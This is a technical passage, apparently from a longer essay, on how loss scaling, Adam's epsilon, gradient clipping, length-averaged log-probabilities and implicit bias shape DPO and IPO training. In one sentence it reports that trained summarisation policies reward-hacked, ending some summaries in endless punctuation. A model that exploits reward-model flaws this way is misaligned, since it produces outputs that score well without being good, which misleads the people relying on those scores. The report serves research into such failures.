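This explains why the losses can agree, but not why they stayed close for five epochs. Kruzhilov's explanation is that one run leads early and the other catches up. While both margins are small, matching ηβ makes them grow at the same rate, so βΔ grows twice as fast in the β = 0.02 run and its loss falls sooner. After half an epoch its loss was lower, at 0.566 against 0.573. But a larger βΔ also makes the gradient fade sooner, so the other run catches up until both reach the tolerance at the same βΔ. Catching up completely depends on the threshold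 model. In the fixed-length account above, the β = 0.02 run would always have the larger βΔ, though its lead would shrink relative to the size of βΔ. Kruzhilov accepts that matching ηβ does not guarantee matching curves.

Three other pairs of runs, with one seed each, had mixed results. On HelpSteer3, the losses agreed to within 0.003, but the KL divergence differed about tenfold. That ratio is uncertain because the smaller value was only about 0.008, and sampling error made its first estimate negative. With Ministral-3B, another small model, the losses agreed to within 0.009, but the KL divergence differed six- to eightfold.

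HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, was the exception. When a three-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained at β = 0.015 and at β = 0.005, again with matched ηβ, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03. The final training losses were 0.62 and 0.53. Kruzhilov suggests that the initial gap had not closed within six epochs, because the data are noisy, the two values of β are further apart and both policies had moved a long way. But this explanation requires the run with the larger β to have the lower loss at first, and after one epoch its loss was higher, at 0.671 against 0.642. The difference between the runs was therefore not only a slower version of the catching-up seen on UltraFeedback.

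The normalised loss does differ between such runs, because at equal βΔ it is proportional to 1/β. In a shorter, single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02. A lower loss does not necessarily mean a better model, since β = 0.01 had the lower win rate under both losses in the full comparison. The normalised loss shows how far a policy has moved, but a separate evaluation is needed to determine whether it moved too far.

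### How Adam cancels the constant

For a single weight, with g_t for the gradient at step t and ρ₁ and ρ₂ for two constants just below 1, Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient are

m_t = ρ₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − ρ₁) g_t

v_t = ρ₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − ρ₂) g_t²

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early in training. Adam corrects this by dividing them by 1 − ρ₁ᵗ and 1 − ρ₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂. It then changes the weight by

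−η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Epsilon (ε) is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Its default in PyTorch is 10⁻⁸.

Now let m̂ and v̂ belong to the normalised loss. The standard loss has gradients β times as large, so its averages are βm̂ and β²v̂, and its update is

−η · βm̂ / (β√v̂ + ε) = −η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε/β)

Epsilon is the only place where the constant survives. As long as ε/β is far smaller than √v̂, both losses give practically the same step at the same learning rate. If ε/β is far larger, the step is approximately −(ηβ/ε) · m̂, which is proportional to β, as under SGD. The two contributions to the denominator are equal at

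β_crit = ε / √v̂

where the step is half as long as it would be with ε = 0. At nine times this β, it is 10% shorter.

Under Adam, therefore, switching from the standard to the normalised loss requires no change to the learning rate, although an exact match also requires dividing ε by β. Multiplying the learning rate by β, as SGD requires, would make every Adam step 100 times too short at β = 0.01. The matched comparisons that Kruzhilov reports all used SGD, so they don't test the Adam rule, which is supported only by the algebra.

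Adam cancels only the β in front of the DPO gradient. The β inside σ remains, so two Adam runs with different values of β still weight the pairs differently. Adam and SGD can also favour different solutions on the same loss, so cancelling the constant does not make them interchangeable.

Kruzhilov estimated β_crit from the logged gradients of two runs with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The calculation divides the gradient's length by the square root of the number of trained parameters to get a typical value of √v̂. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, the initial gradient had length 89 (after division by β) and there were 33 million trained parameters, so the typical value was about 0.015. Dividing 10⁻⁸ by this gives a β_crit of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

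| Run | Stage | β at which steps are half as long | β at which steps are 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 2.7B on HH-RLHF | start | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mamba-2 2.7B on HH-RLHF | end | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback | start | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback | end | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The thresholds fall during training because the gradients grow, so epsilon matters most in the first steps. DPO runs normally use a β between 0.01 and 0.2, and even 0.01 is about 100 times the highest threshold in the table. At default settings, Adam therefore cancels almost all of the constant's effect, which is probably why few practitioners have noticed it.

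To make the effect visible, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B with AdamW at β values of 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, with five seeds each. Only the last setting learned clearly, and in the other three the KL divergence stayed close to zero. (Their losses also stayed near log 2, but with so small a β they would have done so even at a margin of 1,000.)

The result is in the predicted direction, but the formula accounts for only part of it. At β = 10⁻⁶, it predicts steps 39% shorter than normal at the start and 4% shorter at the end, which should slow a run but not stop it. One reason for the mismatch may be that the root-mean-square gradient overstates the typical gradient. On UltraFeedback, the average absolute gradient was only about a quarter of the root mean square. A weight with a gradient of that size would take steps 72% shorter at the start, but only 15% shorter at the end. Rounding may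 also have contributed, since FP16 can turn very small gradients into zeros.

### Two versions of Adam's epsilon

An older case shows epsilon at work in ordinary training. OpenAI published code for its first RLHF paper in 2019, written for TensorFlow, a library that has since lost ground to PyTorch. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set out to reproduce its results with newer libraries. They found that "Adam" meant two slightly different formulas. In the notation used above, PyTorch's update is

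−η · [m_t / (1 − ρ₁ᵗ)] · √(1 − ρ₂ᵗ) / (√v_t + ε√(1 − ρ₂ᵗ))

and TensorFlow's is

−η · [m_t / (1 − ρ₁ᵗ)] · √(1 − ρ₂ᵗ) / (√v_t + ε)

TensorFlow adds epsilon before correcting the average of squared gradients, and PyTorch adds it afterwards. Compared with TensorFlow's, PyTorch's epsilon is therefore effectively multiplied by √(1 − ρ₂ᵗ). With the common choice ρ₂ = 0.999, this factor is 0.03 at the first step and 0.80 after a thousand steps. It approaches 1 as training continues, so the difference between the two formulas disappears. Both appear in the original Adam paper.

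However, the early steps can differ a lot. If a weight's first gradient is 10⁻⁵ and ε is also 10⁻⁵, the first step moves the weight by half the learning rate in PyTorch and by about 3% of it in TensorFlow.

To isolate the effect, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and trained on the same records in PyTorch. They also wrote a version of Adam for PyTorch that follows TensorFlow's formula. The version of their post on Hugging Face's blog gives the state of each policy after two epochs:

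| Measure | OpenAI's code, TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the initial policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens at PPO's clipping limit | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest growth factor of a token's probability | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy had moved about six times as far by the KL measure. It also hit PPO's clipping limit, a cap on how much changing a token's probability can raise the objective, 4.4 times as often. Changing the formula back removed almost the whole difference, so this is stronger evidence about cause than most comparisons between two codebases.

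In full runs, the two versions of Adam performed about equally well for GPT-2. But for GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the KL divergence early in training, up to 17.5 in one seed. Huang and colleagues concluded that the problem is worse for larger models, although two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

This case shows that epsilon can matter in practice when someone sets it well above PyTorch's default, although the loss was not rescaled: the objective, data and nominal settings were the same throughout. Because β_crit is proportional to ε, Kruzhilov's starting thresholds would rise a thousandfold at ε = 10⁻⁵, to 0.00065 for the Qwen run and 0.011 for the Mamba run. A DPO run like the Mamba one, with β = 0.01, would then begin with steps of about half the normal length, and a constant factor in the loss would visibly change its early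 training.

### Clipping, weight decay and a second loss term

Both matching rules assume that the optimiser receives only the gradient of the preference loss, but most training code does more. For example, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses a fairly typical supervised fine-tuning set-up that combines AdamW with a gradient-clipping limit of 1.0 and a weight decay of 0.01.

Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient to a fixed length if it is longer than that, so multiplying the loss by a constant can change whether the gradient is clipped. On the normalised loss, the Qwen run above started with a gradient of length 89, which a limit of 1.0 would cut to 1. On the standard loss with β = 0.01, the length would be 0.89, and the gradient would not be clipped. Under SGD with matched learning rates, the first step on the normalised loss would then be 1/89 as long as on the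 standard loss. Dividing the normalised run's limit by β as well, which makes it 100 here, would restore the match.

Adam removes only part of this difference, because it cancels a factor shared by every gradient in a run, while clipping shrinks long gradients more than short ones. With a clipping threshold of 1, two successive gradients of lengths 50 and 150 are both cut to length 1, so they count equally in Adam's running averages. Dividing the loss by 100 makes the lengths 0.5 and 1.5. Clipping then shortens only the second, to 1, so it counts twice as much as the first. Kruzhilov adds that clipping reduces √v̂ and so raises β_crit. This should rarely matter with the default epsilon, because a gradient of length 1 spread over 33 million parameters averages about 0.00017 per parameter, or 17,000 times epsilon.

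Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step, and its effect depends on where the software applies it. PyTorch's SGD adds a multiple of the weight, λθ, to the gradient. The standard loss then gives a step of −η(βh + λθ), where h is the gradient of the normalised loss. The normalised loss, with its matched learning rate of ηβ, gives −ηβ(h + λθ). The preference term is the same in both steps, but the decay term is β times as large with the normalised loss, so matching the steps also requires dividing that run's λ by β.

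In the original form of Adam, adding λθ to the gradient causes a similar problem, because the constant changes the size of the loss gradient relative to λθ before Adam rescales their sum. AdamW applies the decay separately, outside the ratio of running averages, so both losses get the same decay at the same learning rate. The decay is often small in any case. Over 1,024 steps at a learning rate of at most 10⁻⁵, a decay coefficient of 0.01 shrinks a weight by no more than about 0.01%.

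Rescaling the DPO loss has the largest effect when there is a second loss term, because it then changes the objective itself. Some training recipes add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, −log π(y_w | x), to the DPO loss. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the derivative with respect to log π(y_w | x) is −0.05 for the DPO loss and −1 for the added term, which is 20 times as large. If a developer switches to the normalised loss without changing the added term, the DPO derivative becomes −0.5 and the ratio drops to 2. The total loss is no longer a multiple of the old one, and its minimum can be in a different place. Retuning the learning rate cannot undo this, and neither can Adam, which receives only the sum of the two gradients. The old and new total losses are equivalent up to scale only if the developer divides both terms by β.

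## Summing or averaging token log-probabilities

The effective β of a run can change even if nobody edits β. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and some training code divides this sum by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation. Depending on the response lengths, this either rescales β or produces a different objective.

Write d_w for log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x), d_l for the same quantity in the rejected response, and n_w and n_l for the two lengths in tokens. The ordinary margin is Δ = d_w − d_l. The averaged margin is

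Δ_avg = d_w/n_w − d_l/n_l

### Responses of equal length

If every response has n tokens, Δ_avg is Δ/n, and the DPO loss on averages is −log σ(βΔ/n), which is the ordinary DPO loss with β/n in place of β. Multiplying β by n when switching to averages therefore restores the original loss exactly, and the learning rate needs no change under SGD or Adam. For 200-token responses, β = 20 with averages is the same as β = 0.1 with sums.

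A developer who switches from summing to averaging and leaves β at 0.1 effectively trains at β = 0.0005. The marginal gradient with respect to Δ then starts at −0.00025 instead of −0.05. In Kruzhilov's SGD runs on HelpSteer3, a β of 0.0005 barely changed the policy.

Averaging stops being a mere rescaling when lengths vary between pairs, even if the two responses in each pair match. Each pair then has its own effective β. Suppose that 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first response in each of three pairs, and that the loss for a pair is the mean over its 100 votes:

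| Length of both responses | Best Δ, summed, β = 0.1 | Best Δ, averaged, β = 20 | Initial gradient, summed | Initial gradient, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 10 | 2.5 | −0.023 | −0.092 |
| 200 tokens | 10 | 10 | −0.023 | −0.023 |
| 500 tokens | 10 | 25 | −0.023 | −0.009 |

The averaged loss gives short pairs more influence at the start of training and requires larger total margins on long ones. No single value of β makes the summed loss reproduce this behaviour.

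### Responses of unequal length

When lengths differ within a pair, averaging also changes the direction of that pair's gradient, which a new link function cannot do. The gradient of the averaged margin is

∇Δ_avg = ∇log π(y_w | x)/n_w − ∇log π(y_l | x)/n_l

If a chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, the first update with sums and β = 0.1 weights every token's log-probability by 0.05, upwards in the chosen response and downwards in the rejected one. With averages and β = 20, the weights are 0.1 for each chosen token and 0.025 for each rejected token.

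The two margins can have opposite signs. If a 300-token chosen response has gained 12 in log-probability and a 100-token rejected response has gained 5, Δ is +7. The gains per token are 0.04 and 0.05, so Δ_avg is −0.01. Because the two measures can rank the same pair of responses differently, summed and averaged DPO are not even order-equivalent.

The usual argument for averaging is that summing rewards length. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.01. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, Δ rises by 3 and Δ_avg stays at zero, although the model has learned nothing about what makes one response better.

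Averaging has a length effect of its own, though, which appears in its optimum. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, derive the averaged loss from a modified RLHF problem. They replace the reference's log-probabilities with per-token averages, solve the usual objective, and then undo the averaging. The reward becomes

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

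where |y| is the length of the response. As in DPO, the Z(x) terms cancel within a pair. Solving for the policy instead gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(|y| · [r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)])

so length multiplies the effect of the reward. Responses with a reward above β log Z(x) gain probability and those below it lose probability, in both cases by more if they are long. If β is 10 and this threshold is 0.5, a 100-token response with a reward of 1.0 gains 5 nats (units of natural logarithm), while a 300-token response with a reward of 0.9 gains 12. The ordinary RLHF optimum would favour the better response at any β.

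The paper's formula for undoing the averaging raises each probability to the power |y| and divides by one constant, which works only if all responses are equally long. For example, if a one-token response has probability 0.75 and a two-token response has probability 0.25, averaging gives 0.75 and √0.25 = 0.5, which normalise to 0.6 and 0.4. The paper's inverse turns these into 0.79 and 0.21. Putting the constant inside the power recovers the original values, since 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 and (1.25 × 0.4)² = 0.25. The training loss is still correct because its derivation doesn't depend on this formula.

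### What averaging does to IPO's target

IPO's loss, (Δ − 1/(2β))², gives the margin Δ a finite target, which is meant to stop it from growing without limit. If token log-probabilities are summed and β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats. Two 200-token responses reach it when log-probability rises by an average of 0.0125 nats per token in the preferred response and falls by the same amount in the other.

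With averages, the same formula requires 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats in total for the same two responses. If the reference gives the chosen response's tokens an average log-probability of −1, that response can gain at most 1 nat per token, because no probability exceeds 1. The rejected response must then lose at least 4 nats per token, which makes its tokens typically about 55 times less probable.

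The marginal gradients with respect to Δ, for β = 0.1 and 200-token responses, show how differently the two versions train:

| Δ | DPO, summed | IPO, summed | IPO, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | −10 | −0.050 |
| 5 | −0.038 | 0 | −0.050 |
| 50 | −0.0007 | +90 | −0.048 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | +1,990 | 0 |

Summed IPO pushes hard towards a small margin and pulls the policy back if it overshoots. Averaged IPO happens to start with the same gradient as DPO, but at Δ = 50 its gradient still has 95% of its initial strength, while DPO's has almost vanished. If a run ends far short of the 1,000-nat target, the final margin depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps, and little on the target.

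For responses of equal length, the two versions are related by

(Δ/n − 1/(2β))² = (1/n²) · (Δ − n/(2β))²

Averaged IPO is thus equivalent to summed IPO with β/n, up to a constant factor. Multiplying β by n restores the original target but, unlike in DPO, leaves the loss multiplied by 1/n². For 200 tokens this factor is 1/40,000. SGD would need a higher learning rate to offset it, while Adam would mostly cancel it.

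### One option name, two losses

This difference affected users of TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for fine-tuning language models. Version 0.7.5 (*IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*) added IPO to the library's DPO code, which at first computed IPO from the same summed log-probabilities as DPO. The release notes for version 0.7.11 (*DPO important fixes*) announce a correction to the IPO loss and "consistent results" in new experiments, but don't describe the fault. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite the relevant code change, pull request 1265, as the source of averaging in TRL's IPO.

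For 200-token responses at β = 0.1, the correction raised the target from 5 nats to 1,000. This could happen without any change to the training script, the name of the loss or β.

It is less clear that the original IPO method called for averages. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation page stated in September 2025 that IPO averages log-likelihoods "as per the paper", while DPO sums them. But according to Grinsztajn and colleagues, the paper that introduced IPO doesn't discuss averaging, and its only experiments were on bandits, problems in which the learner picks one of a few actions. A single action has no length to divide by, so those experiments could not distinguish summing from averaging.

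The change also matters for published comparisons. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) told readers to use TRL's development version for IPO because of "a discrepancy". It also describes a Hugging Face comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO, which can learn from single responses marked good or bad. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions, IPO did well with the Zephyr model but had no such advantage with OpenHermes. Any such ranking applies only to the version of IPO tested. A poor score for summed IPO at β = 0.1 could mean that a 5-nat target kept the policy too close to the reference.

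By August 2026, the library's documentation no longer mentioned averaging in its entry for IPO. Reading the code is the only reliable way to find out which loss a given version computes.

### A comparison with β tuned for each version

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested summed and averaged versions of DPO and IPO on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts and short summaries. They started with Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They used a reward model trained on the dataset's preference pairs to relabel which summary in each pair was better and to score the trained policies' summaries. Its labels matched the human labels on 89% of training pairs and about 72% of validation pairs.

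Each method trained for two epochs with Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at five values of β. The best values were:

| Method | Best β, summed | Best β, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The paper's main text gives the best β for averaging as ten times the original, but the values in its appendix differ by a factor of 30, which fits the algebra better. If averaging mostly rescales β, the ratio should be close to the typical response length, and the trained models' summaries were roughly 35 to 70 tokens long. Neighbouring values of β in the sweep differed by a factor of about three, so any closer match would be down to chance. The factor of 30 also gives IPO similar targets in both cases. At β = 0.01 the summed target is 50 nats, and at β = 0.3 the averaged target is about 1.7 nats per token, or 67 nats for a 40-token summary.

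After tuning, the averaged and summed versions still differed in how training progressed. The averaged versions gained reward more slowly, then overtook the summed ones before settling at a similar level. Summaries from the averaged versions were shorter at first but reached a higher peak length by the end of the second epoch. When the researchers read the outputs, they found reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model, under all four methods. It was worse with averaging, where some summaries ended in endless punctuation.

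To exclude this phase, they plotted reward against length for only the first one and a half epochs. There, the averaged versions earned higher rewards than the summed ones at the same length. This suggests that averaging gives a better trade-off between reward and length early in training, but the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing where the hacking began, and the same reward model produced both the labels and the scores. The study also covers only one model and one dataset of short texts. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest that averaging might make the best β depend less on the dataset, but they did not test this.

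### SimPO and current practice

Length-normalised DPO is the averaged loss above, which keeps the reference policy. SimPO averages too, but drops the reference and subtracts a constant γ inside the logistic function:

−log σ(β · [log π(y_w | x)/n_w − log π(y_l | x)/n_l] − γ)

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference, one that gives every token the same probability. This works because SimPO averages token log-probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform reference has a log-probability of −11.5 per token, so its average is the same for every response and cancels within a pair. Summing would instead leave a difference of about 1,150 nats between two responses whose lengths differ by 100 tokens.

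SimPO doesn't use the real reference, so its margins don't start at zero and pairs have unequal weights from the first step. Suppose β = 2 and γ = 1. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 0.5 nats per token starts with a weight of σ(0) = 0.50, and a pair in which it trails by 0.5 starts with σ(2) = 0.88. In DPO, both pairs would start at 0.50.

Summing is still the default for DPO in TRL. The August 2026 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists a length-normalised loss, "sigmoid_norm", as a separate option and credits the SimPO paper with the idea of normalising to counter length bias. Gorbatovski and colleagues generally normalise log-probabilities, which they say often improves numerical stability and training, but they leave DPO unnormalised. In their main experiments they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. Such a search is necessary when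 some methods sum and others average, because the same nominal β could give effective values that differ by a factor of hundreds.

After tuning, the other methods performed about as well as DPO or worse. Averaging therefore seems to have no large general advantage once β is tuned for the loss. However, the comparison doesn't isolate averaging, because the methods also differ in other ways.

### Averages over micro-batches

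The choice of denominator also matters when code averages over a whole batch. If a batch is too large to fit in memory, the code splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients before the optimiser takes a step. This technique, gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the batch at once. An error that drew wide attention in 2024 broke this equivalence for losses averaged over tokens.

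Suppose one micro-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1. The faulty calculation averages each micro-batch separately and then averages the two results, giving 1.5. Each token in the short micro-batch then counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The correct method divides each micro-batch's sum by the number of tokens in the whole batch. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions*, part of a reinforcement-learning library, uses such a global count when it averages a token-level measure of error.

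DPO, IPO and SimPO largely avoid this problem because they compute one loss per pair and average over pairs. If every micro-batch has the same number of pairs, the mean of the micro-batch means equals the mean over the batch. This also holds for the length-normalised versions, because they divide by length within each pair. But if one micro-batch has eight pairs and another has two, averaging their means gives each pair in the smaller one four times as much weight.

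The error can affect recipes that add an ordinary fine-tuning loss to the preference loss. Hugging Face gives the example of MPO, a recipe that weights the DPO loss by 0.8, another preference loss by 0.2 and the fine-tuning loss by 1. If the code averages the fine-tuning term over the tokens in each micro-batch, the error changes the relative weight of different responses in that term but not in the DPO term. The error can affect reinforcement-learning losses averaged over tokens in the same way.

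Even with correct accumulation, the denominator affects the balance between the two terms. At the start of training with β = 0.1, a fine-tuning term summed over a 200-token chosen response affects that response's log-probability 25 times as strongly as MPO's weighted DPO term does. Averaging the fine-tuning term over the 200 tokens instead makes it an eighth as strong as the DPO term.

No choice of denominator makes accumulation exact for TRL's AOT (alignment via optimal transport) family of losses. These losses compare whole distributions of scores, and they estimate those distributions by sorting the examples processed together. Splitting a batch changes which examples are sorted together, and with one pair per micro-batch there is nothing to sort. Hugging Face therefore advises AOT users to make the batch on each processor as large as possible.

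## Different loss curves and optimisers on separable preferences

Even when two losses are scaled and averaged the same way, the preference pairs may not determine a unique model. A language model has billions of weights and a preference dataset usually has tens of thousands of pairs, so many settings of the weights can rank every training pair correctly. The setting a run approaches depends on implicit regularisation, which varies with the shape of the loss and the optimiser.

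The smallest example needs only one pair and two weights. Suppose that raising the first weight makes polite responses more probable, raising the second makes accurate responses more probable, and the margin is linear in both:

Δ = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the changes in the weights since the start of training. The features x₁ and x₂ measure how much more polite and how much more accurate the chosen response is than the rejected one. If the training pair has features (2, 1), then Δ = 2w₁ + w₂. Every point on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 50 has a Δ of 50 and, at β = 0.1, a DPO loss of 0.0067.

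Full-batch gradient descent moves along (2, 1), because the gradient for this pair is always a multiple of (2, 1). It reaches the line at (20, 10). Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1) and reaches the line at (16.7, 16.7).

In one held-out pair, the chosen response is less polite but more accurate, with features (−1, 1.5). Its margin is −5 after gradient descent and +8.3 after sign descent. If the reference gives both responses equal probability, the first model gives the rejected response higher probability and the second favours the chosen one, although both models have the same training loss on the same data. Adam with a negligible epsilon behaves exactly like sign descent here, because the two gradient components shrink in proportion and Adam divides each by its own average size.

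Neither optimiser is better in general. On a held-out pair with features (1, −1.5), gradient descent would be right and sign descent wrong.

### Weights that grow while their direction settles

Preference pairs are separable if some setting of the weights gives all of them a positive margin. In a linear model, doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights. Under gradient descent on a single pair, Δ eventually grows with the logarithm of training time. Each tenfold increase in time then adds about 2.3/β to Δ, or 23 at β = 0.1.

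The direction of the weights can still settle while their length grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it does, and identified the limit. Their theorem assumes a linear model, separable data and gradient descent with a small constant learning rate. The loss must be smooth and fall steadily towards zero, and its slope must shrink exponentially at large margins, as the logistic loss's does. The weights after t steps are then

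w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and in the worst case grows like log log t, so the first term eventually dominates. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction, meaning that for a given Euclidean length (L2 norm) of the weight vector it makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, compute the same solution explicitly.

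This happens because the logistic gradient has size about βe^(−βΔ) at large margins. At β = 0.1, a pair with Δ = 100 therefore has about 150 times the gradient of a pair with Δ = 150. The pairs with the smallest margins dominate each update until their margins catch up with the others. Eventually, only the pairs tied for the smallest margin, the support vectors, determine the direction. The starting point doesn't affect the limiting direction, and neither does β, because changing β is equivalent to rescaling the features and the learning rate.

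The direction converges very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in the direction typically falls only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving the error at step 1,000 takes until about step 1,000,000.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grow, the margins of the examples that the model still gets wrong become more negative, which increases the logistic loss on those examples. In DPO, the ranking may therefore be improving even when the validation loss is rising.

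### What the tail of the loss changes

With a single training pair, the link function cannot affect the direction. Suppose instead that there are nine pairs: eight in which the chosen response is more polite, with features (1, 0), and one in which it is more accurate, with features (0, 1). The scaled margin u = βΔ is βw₁ for each of the first eight pairs and βw₂ for the ninth.

In suitable units of time, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes e^u grow like 8t for the eight pairs and like t for the ninth. The gap between the two scaled margins therefore approaches ln 8, about 2.1. Both margins keep growing, so the gap becomes negligible relative to them. The direction tends to (1, 1), so the eight pairs influence the limiting direction no more than the ninth does.

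A loss of 1/(1 + u) also decreases towards zero, but much more slowly. Its slope is −1/(1 + u)², so (1 + u)³ grows like 24t for the eight pairs and like 3t for the ninth. The ratio of the margins therefore tends to the cube root of 8, which is 2, so the majority keeps its advantage however long training runs and the direction tends to (2, 1).

The other losses give further outcomes on the same nine pairs. In this table β is 0.1, cDPO and rDPO assume that 10% of the votes are wrong, and the last column refers to the held-out pair with features (−1, 1.5):

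| Loss | Weights | Direction | Held-out response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | grow without limit | (1, 1) | chosen |
| 1/(1 + u) | grow without limit | (2, 1) | rejected |
| rDPO | grow without limit | (8, 1) | rejected |
| cDPO | stop at (22, 22) | (1, 1) | chosen |
| IPO | stop at (5, 5) | (1, 1) | chosen |

The rDPO loss has no lower bound, so the theorem does not apply to it. Every pair keeps adding to the weights, and their direction tends to the sum of all the features.

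Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, study linear models trained with any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero. They compare gradient descent with the solution that minimises the loss under a cap on the weights' Euclidean length. If either converges to a direction as training continues and the cap rises, the other converges to the same one. With exponential tails, this is the maximum-margin direction. Polynomial tails, such as 1/(1 + u), also give a limiting direction, but its margin may be poor. For a tail of u^(−b), they construct datasets of n examples on which the smallest margin per unit of weight length shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)), although the best achievable value stays constant. They also construct a loss whose tail alternates between e^(−u) and 1/u, under which the direction never converges.

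Training with IPO's squared loss stops at a finite margin, usually with the weights changed in a different direction from DPO's. Soudry and colleagues note that when a squared loss has many exact solutions, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. For IPO, this is the smallest change in the weights that gives every pair a Δ of exactly 1/(2β), whereas the maximum-margin solution only requires every Δ to reach a minimum value.

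Two pairs with features (1, 0) and (2, 1) show the difference when β = 0.1. The DPO direction tends to (1, 0), which gives the second pair twice the margin of the first. IPO requires both margins to equal 5, so w₁ = 5 and 2w₁ + w₂ = 5, which gives (5, −5). The negative second weight makes accurate responses less probable, although no annotator preferred a less accurate one. Without it, the second pair's margin would be 10 instead of 5. On a held-out pair with features (1, 2), the DPO solution ranks the chosen response higher, while the IPO solution ranks the rejected one higher.

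### The case for a finite target

The paper that introduced IPO argued for a finite target by considering deterministic preferences, in which annotators always choose the same response. The Bradley-Terry model can produce a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero at every finite β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. Real annotators are rarely unanimous, but they appear to be in a dataset with one vote per pair. IPO's target stays finite on such data, and β still controls it.

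The argument identifies a real weakness in DPO, but IPO does not recover how strongly annotators agree. After a single vote, it sets the same target for a pair on which annotators would split 55 to 45 as for one on which they would split 99 to 1. The objection to DPO is also strongest when the model can fit each pair separately. If many similar pairs have conflicting labels and the model has to treat them alike, they act like repeated votes on one pair, and the logistic loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin.

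### Adam with and without epsilon

The relevant length of a weight change is Euclidean for gradient descent and the max norm, the size of the largest change to any single weight, for sign descent. On the training pair with features (2, 1), the best change of Euclidean length 1 is along (2, 1) and gives a Δ of √5, about 2.24. If instead no weight may change by more than 1, the best change is (1, 1), which gives a Δ of 3.

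Published results on Adam seem to disagree about which of these it maximises. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam without epsilon reaches the largest max-norm margin. They describe an earlier proof by Wang and colleagues, in which Adam with a positive epsilon eventually reaches the largest Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconcile the two by following a single run with a small epsilon:

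| Epsilon | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Largest max-norm margin in the limit | Zhang and colleagues |
| Fixed and positive | Largest Euclidean margin in the limit | Wang and colleagues |
| Fixed, small and positive | Nearly the largest max-norm margin first, a large Euclidean margin only much later | Fan and Szepesvári |

Once the gradients are small compared with epsilon, Adam's updates become proportional to them. By then the weights have grown large in the max-norm direction, and the ranking won't change until the new updates outweigh that earlier growth.

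In the one-pair example with β = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the smaller of the two gradients equals ε when Δ is about 161 and the loss is about 10⁻⁷. The weights are then near (54, 54), and the held-out margin is about +27. With a constant learning rate, turning that margin negative takes tens of billions of times as many steps as the run took to reach this point.

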